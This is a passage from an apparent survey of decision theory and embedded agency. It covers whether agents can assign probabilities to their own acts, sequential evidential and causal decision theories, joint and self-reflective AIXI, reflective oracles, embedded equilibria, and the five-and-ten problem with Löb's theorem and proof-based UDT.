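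One of Spohn's arguments concerns the odds at which someone would bet on an event, which philosophers often use to measure how probable she thinks it is. Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with an agent for whom act A is worth 4 less than act B. Suppose a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15. Winning would gain her 5, which is enough to make A the better act, so she takes the bet and does A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the odds are the same, but she would gain only 2, so she turns it down and does B. Whether she bets depends on the size of the gain, so no fixed odds could serve as her probability for A.

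Rabinowicz agrees that the agent has no betting odds for A but thinks she may still have a probability for it. The offer of a bet gives her a reason to do A, so it changes the probability it is meant to measure. He also argues that the betting argument would rule out probabilities for future acts, which Levi allows, because a bet today can give someone a reason to act next year.

Spohn also argues that an agent has no use for probabilities for her own options, because she picks the option she likes best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz replies that this wouldn't make the probabilities harmful, and that she may have formed them on good evidence before she started deliberating. They could also save her effort, because she needn't think hard about an unattractive option that she will probably not take. And they help to explain why some decisions are unstable. Suppose she can hide in either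 of two cities from a pursuer who is good at predicting where she will go. The more she leans towards one city, the more likely he is to be waiting there, and the more attractive the other becomes.

Levi's argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent has a probability for an option, it equals the price at which she would consider a bet that pays 1 on that option fair.
2. Suppose she has two options and prefers a to b. She can do a and buy a bet on a at the same time, and she loses nothing by this at any price up to 1. Her fair price is therefore 1, and she is certain that she will do a.
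3. If she is certain that she will do a, then b is no longer an option for her.
4. The only options she has are therefore the best ones, and the principles of rational choice never rule anything out.
5. Those principles ought to rule out some options, at least sometimes, so she should not assign probabilities to her options.

Levi doesn't claim that assigning probabilities to one's own options is incoherent. An agent could do so if she accepted that the principles of choice never rule out any option. She could also have probabilities for her options that play no part in her bets or expected utilities, but Levi considers those probabilities useless.

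Rabinowicz objects to the claim that the fair price is 1. An agent may be willing to do a and buy the bet together without being willing to buy the bet on its own. Similarly, a driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if she is unsure whether she will change lanes. Levi answers that the agent controls the whole combination, so she has no such uncertainty. If she did, she would be betting on something she wasn't deciding.

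The argument can be made without betting. In 1979 the philosopher Frederic Schick considered an agent who knows what she believes, what she wants and how she makes choices, and who expects none of this to change before she chooses. She can work out what she will do, and once she has, she is certain of it and has nothing left to decide.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, argues that agents need beliefs about their own decisions, because an agent isn't free to do A unless she believes that deciding to do A would cause her to do it. He accepts that she is certain of her act once she has decided, but not that she was certain while deliberating. He also denies that being certain she won't do something makes her unable to do it, since her evidence is her own decision, which she can change. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes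 Prediction*, likewise holds that someone who is certain to choose the red wine can still choose the white. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think the dispute is partly over words, because the two sides mean different things by "credence" (degree of belief).

The outcome matters for Newcomb's problem. Levi thinks it isn't a proper decision problem, because its usual description commits the agent to probabilities for her own choice. Rabinowicz suggests that EDT could manage with only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, provided that it takes them as basic and doesn't calculate them from the probabilities of acts. But he also points out that an agent who has conditional probabilities in both directions is committed to a probability for her act. Suppose she thinks that the prediction matches the choice 99% of the time, whichever of the two she is given. Let x be the probability that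 she one-boxes and y the probability that the box is full. Then

x = 0.99y + 0.01(1 − y) and y = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x)

and the only solution is x = y = 0.5.

Herrmann thinks each side violates one of his conditions. Spohn and Levi violate richness by leaving the agent's choice out of her beliefs. Joyce and Hájek violate austerity by giving her the power to do something she is certain she won't do.

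### Desirability tracking

Herrmann's alternative also gives the agent a way to tell which propositions are up to her, which Jeffrey's theory lacked. On his account, she controls a proposition if its probability follows its desirability as she learns more, which he calls desirability tracking. Full control requires that, for each option, there is something she might learn that would make it better than all the others. It also requires that she is certain to take an option whenever what she learns makes it the best.

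Suppose the driver turns on the radio before she leaves. It works half the time, whatever the weather, and when it works it correctly reports whether it will rain. On the earlier figures, the seaside road is worth 5.2 to her if she hears nothing, 1 if she hears that it will rain and 6.25 if she hears that it won't. The highway is always worth 5. The table gives the probability that she travels by the highway, first when she drives and then when a friend drives her and picks the road by tossing a coin.

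| What she hears | She drives | Her friend drives |
|---|---|---|
| Radio not yet on | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 1 | 0.5 |
| No rain | 0 | 0.5 |

When she is the driver, the probability that they take the highway starts at 0.1, because rain has a probability of 0.2 and she will hear about it half the time. The probability then goes to 1 if the highway turns out to be better and to 0 otherwise, so she controls the route. When she is the passenger, she would also prefer the highway on hearing that it will rain, but her preference doesn't make them any more likely to take it.

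The driver is certain that she never takes the highway in dry weather, so she gives "highway and no rain" probability zero, and its desirability is undefined. To cover this case, Herrmann adjusts the definition to let "nothing" count as what the driver learns in favour of an option. The seaside road passes the test because she takes it by default.

The driver can predict her choice while she deliberates because she still has something to learn. Once she has learned it, she is certain of her choice, and Herrmann agrees with Levi that she then has no decision left to make. In Herrmann's account, the agent never regards several acts as open to her and then picks one. Levi distinguished rational agents from rational automata, which can predict their own choices, and Herrmann accepts that on his view we may only be able to see ourselves as automata.

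Some agents have only partial control over what they do. A runner may decide to run a marathon and still think that she might give up. For such cases, Herrmann requires only that the probability of the best option rise. To isolate the effect of the agent's deliberation, he compares the option's probability given some fact with its probability given that she learns the fact. For the driver, the probability of taking the highway is 0.5 given that it will rain and 1 given that she hears it will. With three or more options, he also requires that none of the others become more probable. Otherwise the probability of the worst option could rise along with that of the best, and the agent could end up worse off.

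Herrmann leaves open whether passing the test is sufficient for control, and there is reason to doubt it. Suppose the passenger's friend stops tossing coins, listens to the same radio and has the same preferences as she does. Her probabilities will then be those in the driver's column, but her friend still decides. What she hears is evidence of the route they will take, but her hearing it doesn't affect the route. Herrmann mentions that the test could use causal probabilities instead of conditional ones, which would exclude the passenger. It would also bring the disagreement between EDT and CDT into the definition of an option.

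The account doesn't cover limited reasoning. Herrmann's agent has a probability for every proposition she could consider, and Bolker's theorem requires that each proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end, so no finite machine could store all the probabilities individually. Orseau and Ring's best program does fit inside its world, but to identify it we would need to know what would happen to every other program of the permitted length in that world.

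Herrmann leaves room for uncertainty about mathematics. His agent's possible worlds are those she considers possible, so if she hasn't finished a calculation, she can have a world for each answer it might give. Finishing the calculation then counts as learning something, just as hearing the radio does. But he gives no rule for how probable she should consider each answer before she finishes.

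## Agents that predict their own actions, given unlimited computation

An agent with unlimited computing power never has to guess the answer to an unfinished calculation, but it may still be unsure which world it lives in and what it will do next. Several groups have worked out how such an agent could predict its own actions along with everything else, and how it should choose actions while also predicting them.

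### Evidential and causal choice over many steps

Everitt and colleagues extended their one-step model to an agent that takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ at each step t, up to a fixed last step m. The hidden state s now influences every action and percept, and each action and percept influences all later ones. The agent's world-model μ therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's future actions as well as its future percepts.

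A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations. To work out what a policy is worth, the agent needs a probability for the next percept after each history h, and the three theories calculate it differently:

- Sequential action-evidential theory uses μ(eₜ | h, aₜ), which conditions on the next action.
- Sequential policy-evidential theory uses μ(eₜ | h, aₜ, π), which also conditions on everything the policy π would do from step t + 1 to step m.
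- Sequential causal theory uses μ(eₜ | h, do(aₜ)), which treats the next action as an intervention.

In each case the agent adds up the expected utilities of the remaining percepts, and it considers only plans that it would still want to follow when the time came. All three theories, including CDT, treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state. CDT has no separate policy version. Everitt and colleagues proved that the two versions would give the same probabilities, since intervening on later actions provides no evidence about the present.

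They programmed the three theories and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | two boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, two boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
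| Sequential toxoplasmosis | see the doctor, don't pet | skip the doctor, don't pet | see the doctor, pet |

The contract costs 300,000 dollars, and the agent can sign it before the predictor makes its forecast. An agent that signs owes another 2,000 dollars if it takes both boxes, which makes one-boxing the better choice even for a causal agent. The causal agent expects 700,000 dollars if it signs and 501,000 if it refuses, so it pays for a commitment that the evidential agents don't need. In the next problem, the evidential agents turn down free information. If they saw inside the opaque box, their choice would no longer be evidence about its contents, and they would take both boxes. The action-evidential agent expects 501,000 dollars if it looks and 990,000 if it doesn't.

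Sequential toxoplasmosis is the only one of the five problems on which the two evidential theories disagree. The infection rate, the petting rates and the utility of −10 for being ill are the same as in the one-step version, but a doctor can now remove the parasite for a fee of 4. Among agents that do not visit the doctor, the healthy ones always meet a kitten and the infected ones meet one a fifth of the time.

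Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because an agent that meets one and refuses has only a 1/21 chance of being infected. The action-evidential agent doesn't count this refusal as evidence until it happens. It gives itself a 0.4 chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten, so skipping the doctor has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3, and it therefore pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole plan at the outset, including the refusal, which lowers its probability of being infected from 1/2 to 11/31. Skipping the doctor then has an expected utility of about −3.5, so it stays at home.

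That drop to 11/31 depends on how many idle moves the model includes. An agent that has fallen ill without meeting a kitten still makes a second move, which has no effect, and the model gives each of its two possible moves a probability of 1/2. Since a plan has to specify this move, conditioning on the plan halves the weight of the cases in which the agent falls ill early. If only one idle move were available, the same calculation would give −210/41, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

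The world-model must still give every action a positive probability, and must now do so in every situation. This makes the model wrong about the agent, whose actual policy is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because they want to study problems caused by planning rather than by poor modelling.

They judge a theory by how much utility it earns. CDT does badly on the Newcomb problems and EDT does badly on the toxoplasmosis ones, so they conclude that neither is the final answer. The causal theory also depends on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and the randomness of the percepts, and they know of no general principle for dividing it. They don't consider any of the three theories fully physicalistic, their word for naturalised, because the world-model doesn't contain the agent's own algorithm. For example, a causal graph has no arrow for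 the logical connection between the twins' moves.

### Joint AIXI

Everitt and colleagues assume the agent already has an accurate world-model. AIXI learns one, but its hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs, so they can't predict them. The most direct remedy is Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts.

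Taking an action changes the weights joint AIXI gives its hypotheses. If one hypothesis gives an action a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, taking the action multiplies the odds of the first against the second by nine before any percept arrives. Joint AIXI therefore follows the action-evidential theory, with the hypothesis as the hidden state.

The difficulty is with learning. Working out the best action takes more computing power than any of the agent's hypotheses has, so none of them describes the process that produces its actions. The usual guarantee that predictions converge to the truth no longer applies. Wyeth and Hutter therefore looked at the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

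In one example environment, each percept repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, all of them uncomputable, joint AIXI never reliably learns this. Its probability for the correct percept keeps falling at least some fixed amount below 1, however many percepts it receives. Ordinary AIXI does learn the environment, because the weight it gives to the copying program doesn't depend on how likely the actions were.

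Joint AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1, as can ordinary AIXI's. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, even when an adversary picks the actions. Since rescaling fixes the failure in the copying environment, the missing probability there must have gone to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

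Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave when it picks its own actions. It may never produce one of the sequences on which it fails, and learning to predict what follows the actions it takes doesn't guarantee that those actions are good.

### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI would have the usual guarantees if the process generating its actions were among its own hypotheses. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the game of matching pennies to illustrate why this is hard to arrange. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

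Suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code. If the first plays heads and the second predicts it, the second plays tails. But if the first predicts that, it plays tails as well, so they can't both predict correctly. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, neither ever finishes. Giving them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program stops, doesn't help, because the device can't determine this for programs that themselves use a halting oracle, as the players now do.

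A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose between them at random.

This last rule deals with the liar paradox. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with a probability of 1/2, M outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and both answers are acceptable. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all such questions at once.

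An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let U(0) and U(1) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. It asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. The agent never runs E, so it can't get stuck in a loop with another agent that is reasoning about it.

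In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's E outputs 1 with probability y, and the second player's with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, and y would be 0. Similarly, if y were below 1/2, it would have to be 1. So x and y must both be 1/2, and the randomness in the players' choices comes entirely from the oracle's answers.

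Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Game theory normally starts from a list of players, but here the players are programs inside the environment, like everything else in it.

The agent still needs to know what would happen if it took each action, so Fallenstein and colleagues assume it has a program that computes this. For the action the agent actually takes, the program's output must match what really happens. For other actions they use CDT, which replaces only this agent's output, without changing the other agents' programs. Two identical agents of this kind therefore defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whichever reflective oracle they share, because mutual defection is the only Nash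 equilibrium.

### The grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know what game they are playing but begin uncertain about each other's strategies, and who learn by Bayes' rule as the game is repeated. They required each player's prior to give positive probability to what the other players actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. Under this condition, the players' predictions converge to the truth, and play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

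*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that makes this condition hard to satisfy. Suppose Ann's best strategy isn't among Bob's hypotheses about her. Adding it changes Bob's beliefs and so may change his best strategy, which may now be missing from Ann's hypotheses. Adding that one may in turn change Ann's best strategy. We need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best strategies of agents who use it to predict each other.

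Reflective oracles make it possible to define a set of hypotheses that includes the agent itself. Let the hypotheses be all programs that can consult a particular reflective oracle. A program with the same oracle can compute the weighted mixture of these hypotheses and a best response to it. The agent is therefore a program of this type, and so is any environment made up of such agents and ordinary computable parts. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this construction in 2015 to define reflective AIXI, which can learn about a world that contains other agents like itself.

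Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a computer can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, although it may never be able to tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter note that this is better than any known result for AIXI itself, and they see it as a possible route to practical approximations.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) constructed a class of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements, so that players eventually come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. Before then, the players may depart from classical game theory. For example, a player who has mostly seen an opponent choose rock may choose paper instead of picking at random.

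Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all the players use the same oracle, but without it players can fail to coordinate. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can keep left or right. Under one reflective oracle both keep left, and under another both keep right. If the drivers consulted different oracles, they could collide.

### Embedded equilibria

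Reflective AIXI still treats its own actions as inputs to the environment. Meulemans and colleagues combined the grain of truth with joint prediction and evidential choice. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" λ, which assigns a probability to every sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, and so describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent's world-model ρ is a mixture of universes with weights w(λ), which the agent updates after each of its own actions as well as each percept.

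The world-model contains a self-model, ρ(a | h), which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which predicts the percept that follows. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward when actions are drawn from the policy and percepts from the environment model. This is the action-evidential theory again. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this theory to CDT because it opens up more ways to cooperate. They add that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions.

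The agent must have a grain of uncertainty, meaning that it gives every history and action a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

Putting the agent into its own hypotheses makes no difference by itself. If the prior treats the agent's policy π and its environment ν as independent, the agent behaves exactly like a Cartesian one. Meulemans and colleagues measure the departure from independence by

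log [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))]

where λ is the universe made up of π and ν. The value is positive if the policy and the environment are more probable together than they would be if they were independent, as when the environment contains a copy of the agent.

A prior that favours short programs produces such connections. Suppose describing an agent takes 100 bits. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 200 bits, but describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 100, so the prior gives a universe with two copies roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff-style prior always connects the agent's policy with its environment.

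Their main convergence theorem is about repeated games in which the agents see all of each other's moves and know their own payoffs. The agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own world-model.
2. Each agent's world-model and the true probabilities of how play will go differ by at most ε for any event.

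The theorem assumes that each agent's world-model has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, and that the agent always plays an exact embedded best response. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a finite time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in such an equilibrium for the rest of the game. The grain of truth is a stronger assumption here than in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because the truth now includes the agent's own policy. That policy depends on the prior, so changing the prior also changes what the prior has to contain.

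Agents can learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the twins' game. Two agents run the same program without knowing it, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability 0.2 to the other being an exact copy and 0.8 to it being an unrelated agent whose policy is drawn at random from the same prior.

Let p be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and c the chance that an unrelated agent would cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2 × (p + (1 − p)c), and defecting is worth 1 + 2 × (1 − p)c. The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent cooperates once p exceeds 1/2.

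Both agents therefore defect at first. Copies always make the same move and unrelated agents may not, so each round of matching moves raises p. After some rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the opponent is a copy are 0.2 to 0.8m, where m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in all those rounds. Suppose m is 0.5 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.2 after three. Then p rises from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56, and both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If m never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. The theorem allows both outcomes, and the prior determines which one occurs.

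The theorem also does not guarantee sensible behaviour, because the equilibrium's second condition tests beliefs only against what actually happens. An agent that always cooperates never sees what would have followed a defection. In more general environments, where the agent also has to learn what its rewards are, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes any departure from its routine would be a disaster will keep to the routine and never discover its mistake, unless something forces it to explore.

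They also show that a Cartesian agent can learn to cooperate in the same game if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. This hypothesis is causally false, since the other player chooses at the same time and can't see the move. Meulemans and colleagues think a high prior on "the other agent is like me" is easier to justify than one on "my move causes the other's". Simplicity doesn't clearly support this view, because a program that copies its input is very short. Wyeth and Hutter describe copying as the simplest possible environment.

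The theorem applies widely only if the grain of truth holds for a large class of universes. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also define an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, and prove that it exists. It answers queries about the probabilities in the mixture ρ, whose universes may also query it. The inductor leaves out programs that never finish, to which a reflective oracle may assign arbitrary outputs. However, all agents using the inductor must have the same prior, and each can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

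### Agents that don't assume they control their future actions

An agent that uses an embedded best response plans on the assumption that it will pick the best action at every later step, whatever its self-model predicts. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead picks the action that would be best if its later actions followed its self-model's predictions. It has one set of probabilities for the environment and another for the policy it is running. As it repeatedly picks actions that improve on the predicted policy, it learns to predict those improvements too, and in effect plans further and further ahead.

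Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses. They gave no example in which this assumption holds, but later work has provided one using reflective oracles.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) combines this one-step choice with a reflective oracle and a single distribution over actions and percepts, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. His example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it doesn't predict its own actions; Wyeth remarks that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions in those rooms don't depend on its choices.

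Wyeth also argues that the choice between one joint distribution and two separate ones matters less than it seems. With a reflective oracle, each kind of world-model gives positive weight to the other, so Self-AIXI can come close to learning that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. On this view, the two agents differ in their priors, which experience can override.

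An agent that doesn't assume it will carry out its plans may be too cautious. In Wyeth's sink-or-swim example, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, which is worth 1. If self-reflective AIXI assigns only a 40% probability to swimming once it is in the water, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays on the island and never learns that it would have swum.

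The convergence proof for Self-AIXI excludes such cases with a technical condition. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition is false for Solomonoff-style mixtures. Wyeth tried to replace it with the assumption that the agent starts out nearly certain that it will keep choosing by the same rule. He has since marked his proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

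A similar difficulty arises if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action. Its distribution gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero. But Wyeth leaves open what happens when the agent has to judge an action by its expected consequences after giving that action a probability very close to zero.

### Computation that has not finished

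Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that real agents have limited computing power. They hope that studying unlimited agents will separate the difficulties caused by those limits from the ones caused by being part of the world. The drawback is that a reflective oracle removes logical uncertainty. An agent with one may not know which program describes its world, but it can find out the probability of each output of any given program without waiting for the program to run.

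As Wyeth points out, an agent with unlimited computation has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. It also never has to decide how long to think, which is the decision Soares's Heating Up game depends on. In the game, a box lets an agent take one prize, or all ten if the agent can solve a very long computation, but the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's hardware. If computing generates no heat, the agent can take all ten without risking them.

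A reflective oracle removes logical uncertainty, and limit computability doesn't show how to reason under it. A machine that approximates the oracle has a guess at each moment, but the convergence proof doesn't establish how likely that guess is to be right when the agent has to act. In the twins' game, a program that tries to predict its twin by running it starts an endless regress, because the twin runs a copy of the program in turn. The program has to stop the simulation at some point and choose, so it needs a probability for an output it hasn't computed.

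## Judging actions the agent can prove it will not take

A deterministic agent that knows its own source code and is logically omniscient is certain which action it will take, so it gives every other action a probability of zero. EDT evaluates an action by conditioning on it, which requires dividing by its probability. For an action the agent will not take, this gives 0/0, which is undefined. The agent therefore can't compare the action it will take with any alternative, and has no basis for choosing it.

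An agent can avoid the division by using proofs instead of probabilities. For each action, it looks for a proof of "if I take this action, I will get this outcome", then picks the action with the best outcome. But in standard logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so if the agent will not take an action, every statement of the form "if I take it, then Y" is true. If the agent can prove that it will not take the action, it can also prove all of these statements, by the principle of explosion.

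### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with an agent that may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The universe is a program U() that runs the agent A() and returns 5 if A() returns 5, and 10 if A() returns 10. The agent's program does the following:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic of sentences of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
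2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the obvious sentence to prove has x = 5 and y = 10, and one would therefore expect the agent to find nothing in favour of the 5 and return 10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0", and suppose for the moment that Peano arithmetic proves P.

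1. The agent's search finds this proof, or another one with x greater than y, so A() returns 5.
2. U() then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A() doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. P is therefore true.

So if P is provable, P is true. The four steps only describe what two programs do, so they can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves the sentence "if P is provable, then P". It then also proves P, by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

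Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake. The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that taking the 10 would pay nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P be the arithmetical sentence "there is a proof of P in Peano arithmetic", and let → stand for "if … then". Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence P, if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P. In symbols:

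□(□P → P) → □P

Peano arithmetic proves □P → P only when it can prove P. This is surprising because people who trust Peano arithmetic accept □P → P for every P. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so if Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1.

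The proof of Löb's theorem uses quining to build a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P, or "if L is provable, then P". Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable, since it is equivalent to L.
2. □L is provable too, because Peano arithmetic can check the proof of L.
3. P follows from these two sentences, so P is provable. This establishes □L → □P.
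4. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so this is a proof of L. Checking it gives □L, and step 4 then gives P.

### Longer searches and shorter proofs

More time doesn't help, because the agent goes wrong only if it searches long enough to find the spurious proof. It also can't learn from experience, because it never takes the 10 and so never sees the payoff.

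The example depends on the agent treating its two actions differently. It takes the 5 if it finds a suitable proof and the 10 by default. An agent could instead look for any proof that gives the payoffs of both actions, and act on the first one it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the true payoffs follow easily from the code of U().

However, spurious proofs can be short too, and Demski and Garrabrant note that they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. For example, U() might need a very long computation to find the payoff for the 10. A genuine proof about that payoff has to follow the computation, but a spurious proof only has to establish that the agent doesn't take the 10. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev, adds that someone could defeat any test based on length by choosing a formal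 system that makes the genuine proofs long.

Checking proofs carefully does not protect the agent either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside and, if the proof is valid, takes whichever action it shows to be best. A malicious program can then supply a proof that is valid but spurious.

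We can easily see that the agent should take the 10, because we can imagine replacing A() with a program that returns 10 and see that U() would pay it more. Demski and Garrabrant reply that we can do this only because we have already divided the universe into the agent and a remainder where we can substitute a different agent, and making that division is most of the difficulty. The agent has to find itself, and any copies of itself, in the code of the universe without being given that division.

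### Proof-based UDT

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a procedure that avoids the trap by searching in a particular order. They call it proof-based UDT, because it is a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy before it observes anything. In the examples here there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just an action. The procedure receives the code of an environment E() and an agent A(), and it looks for the agent's best action:

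1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Take each outcome o in turn and, for each outcome, go through the actions a. Return the first a for which Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then E() = o".
3. If there is no such proof for any outcome, return the first action on the list.

The procedure needs a halting oracle to determine whether a given sentence has a proof. The oracle determines whether a program that checks every possible proof in turn, and stops only when it finds a proof of that sentence, would ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein therefore offer the procedure as a definition of the best action and don't expect anyone to run it.

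In the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure first searches for a proof that some action leads to 3. There is none, because the twins always match, so cooperating gets 2 and defecting gets 1. The procedure then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and returns "cooperate". Nobody has to specify where the twin is, because the proof covers every place where E() runs A().

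The procedure can fail when we ask it about a different agent. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that A() doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If Med comes before High in the list of actions, the procedure wrongly returns Med as the best action. It isn't clear what a right answer would mean for such a program, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent too.

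The procedure does work when A() is the procedure itself. In the twins' game, if Peano arithmetic could prove that A() doesn't cooperate, it could also prove "if A() = cooperate, then E() = 3". The procedure looks for this proof first, so it would return "cooperate", and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Similarly, if it could prove that A() doesn't defect, it could prove that defecting leads to 3, and the procedure would return "defect". So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it can't rule out either action, and the only outcomes it can prove for them are the real ones. In other problems it may be able to rule out an action, but only if the agent really does get the best outcome on the list.

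Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any ordinary program that stops, but A() uses an oracle. To prove what A() returns in the twins' game, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that certain sentences have no proofs. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so Peano arithmetic would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The five-and-ten agent and proof-based UDT therefore respond to spurious proofs in opposite ways. The five-and-ten agent finds a proof that the 10 pays nothing and avoids the 10, which makes the proof's conclusion true. Proof-based UDT looks for the best outcome first, so a spurious proof would make it take the action it had supposedly ruled out. For example, if it considers the 5 before the 10, it starts by looking for a proof that the 5 pays ten dollars. Such a proof could exist only if the agent provably didn't take the 5, but finding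 it would make the agent take the 5. No such proof exists, so the agent goes on to the 10 and takes it.

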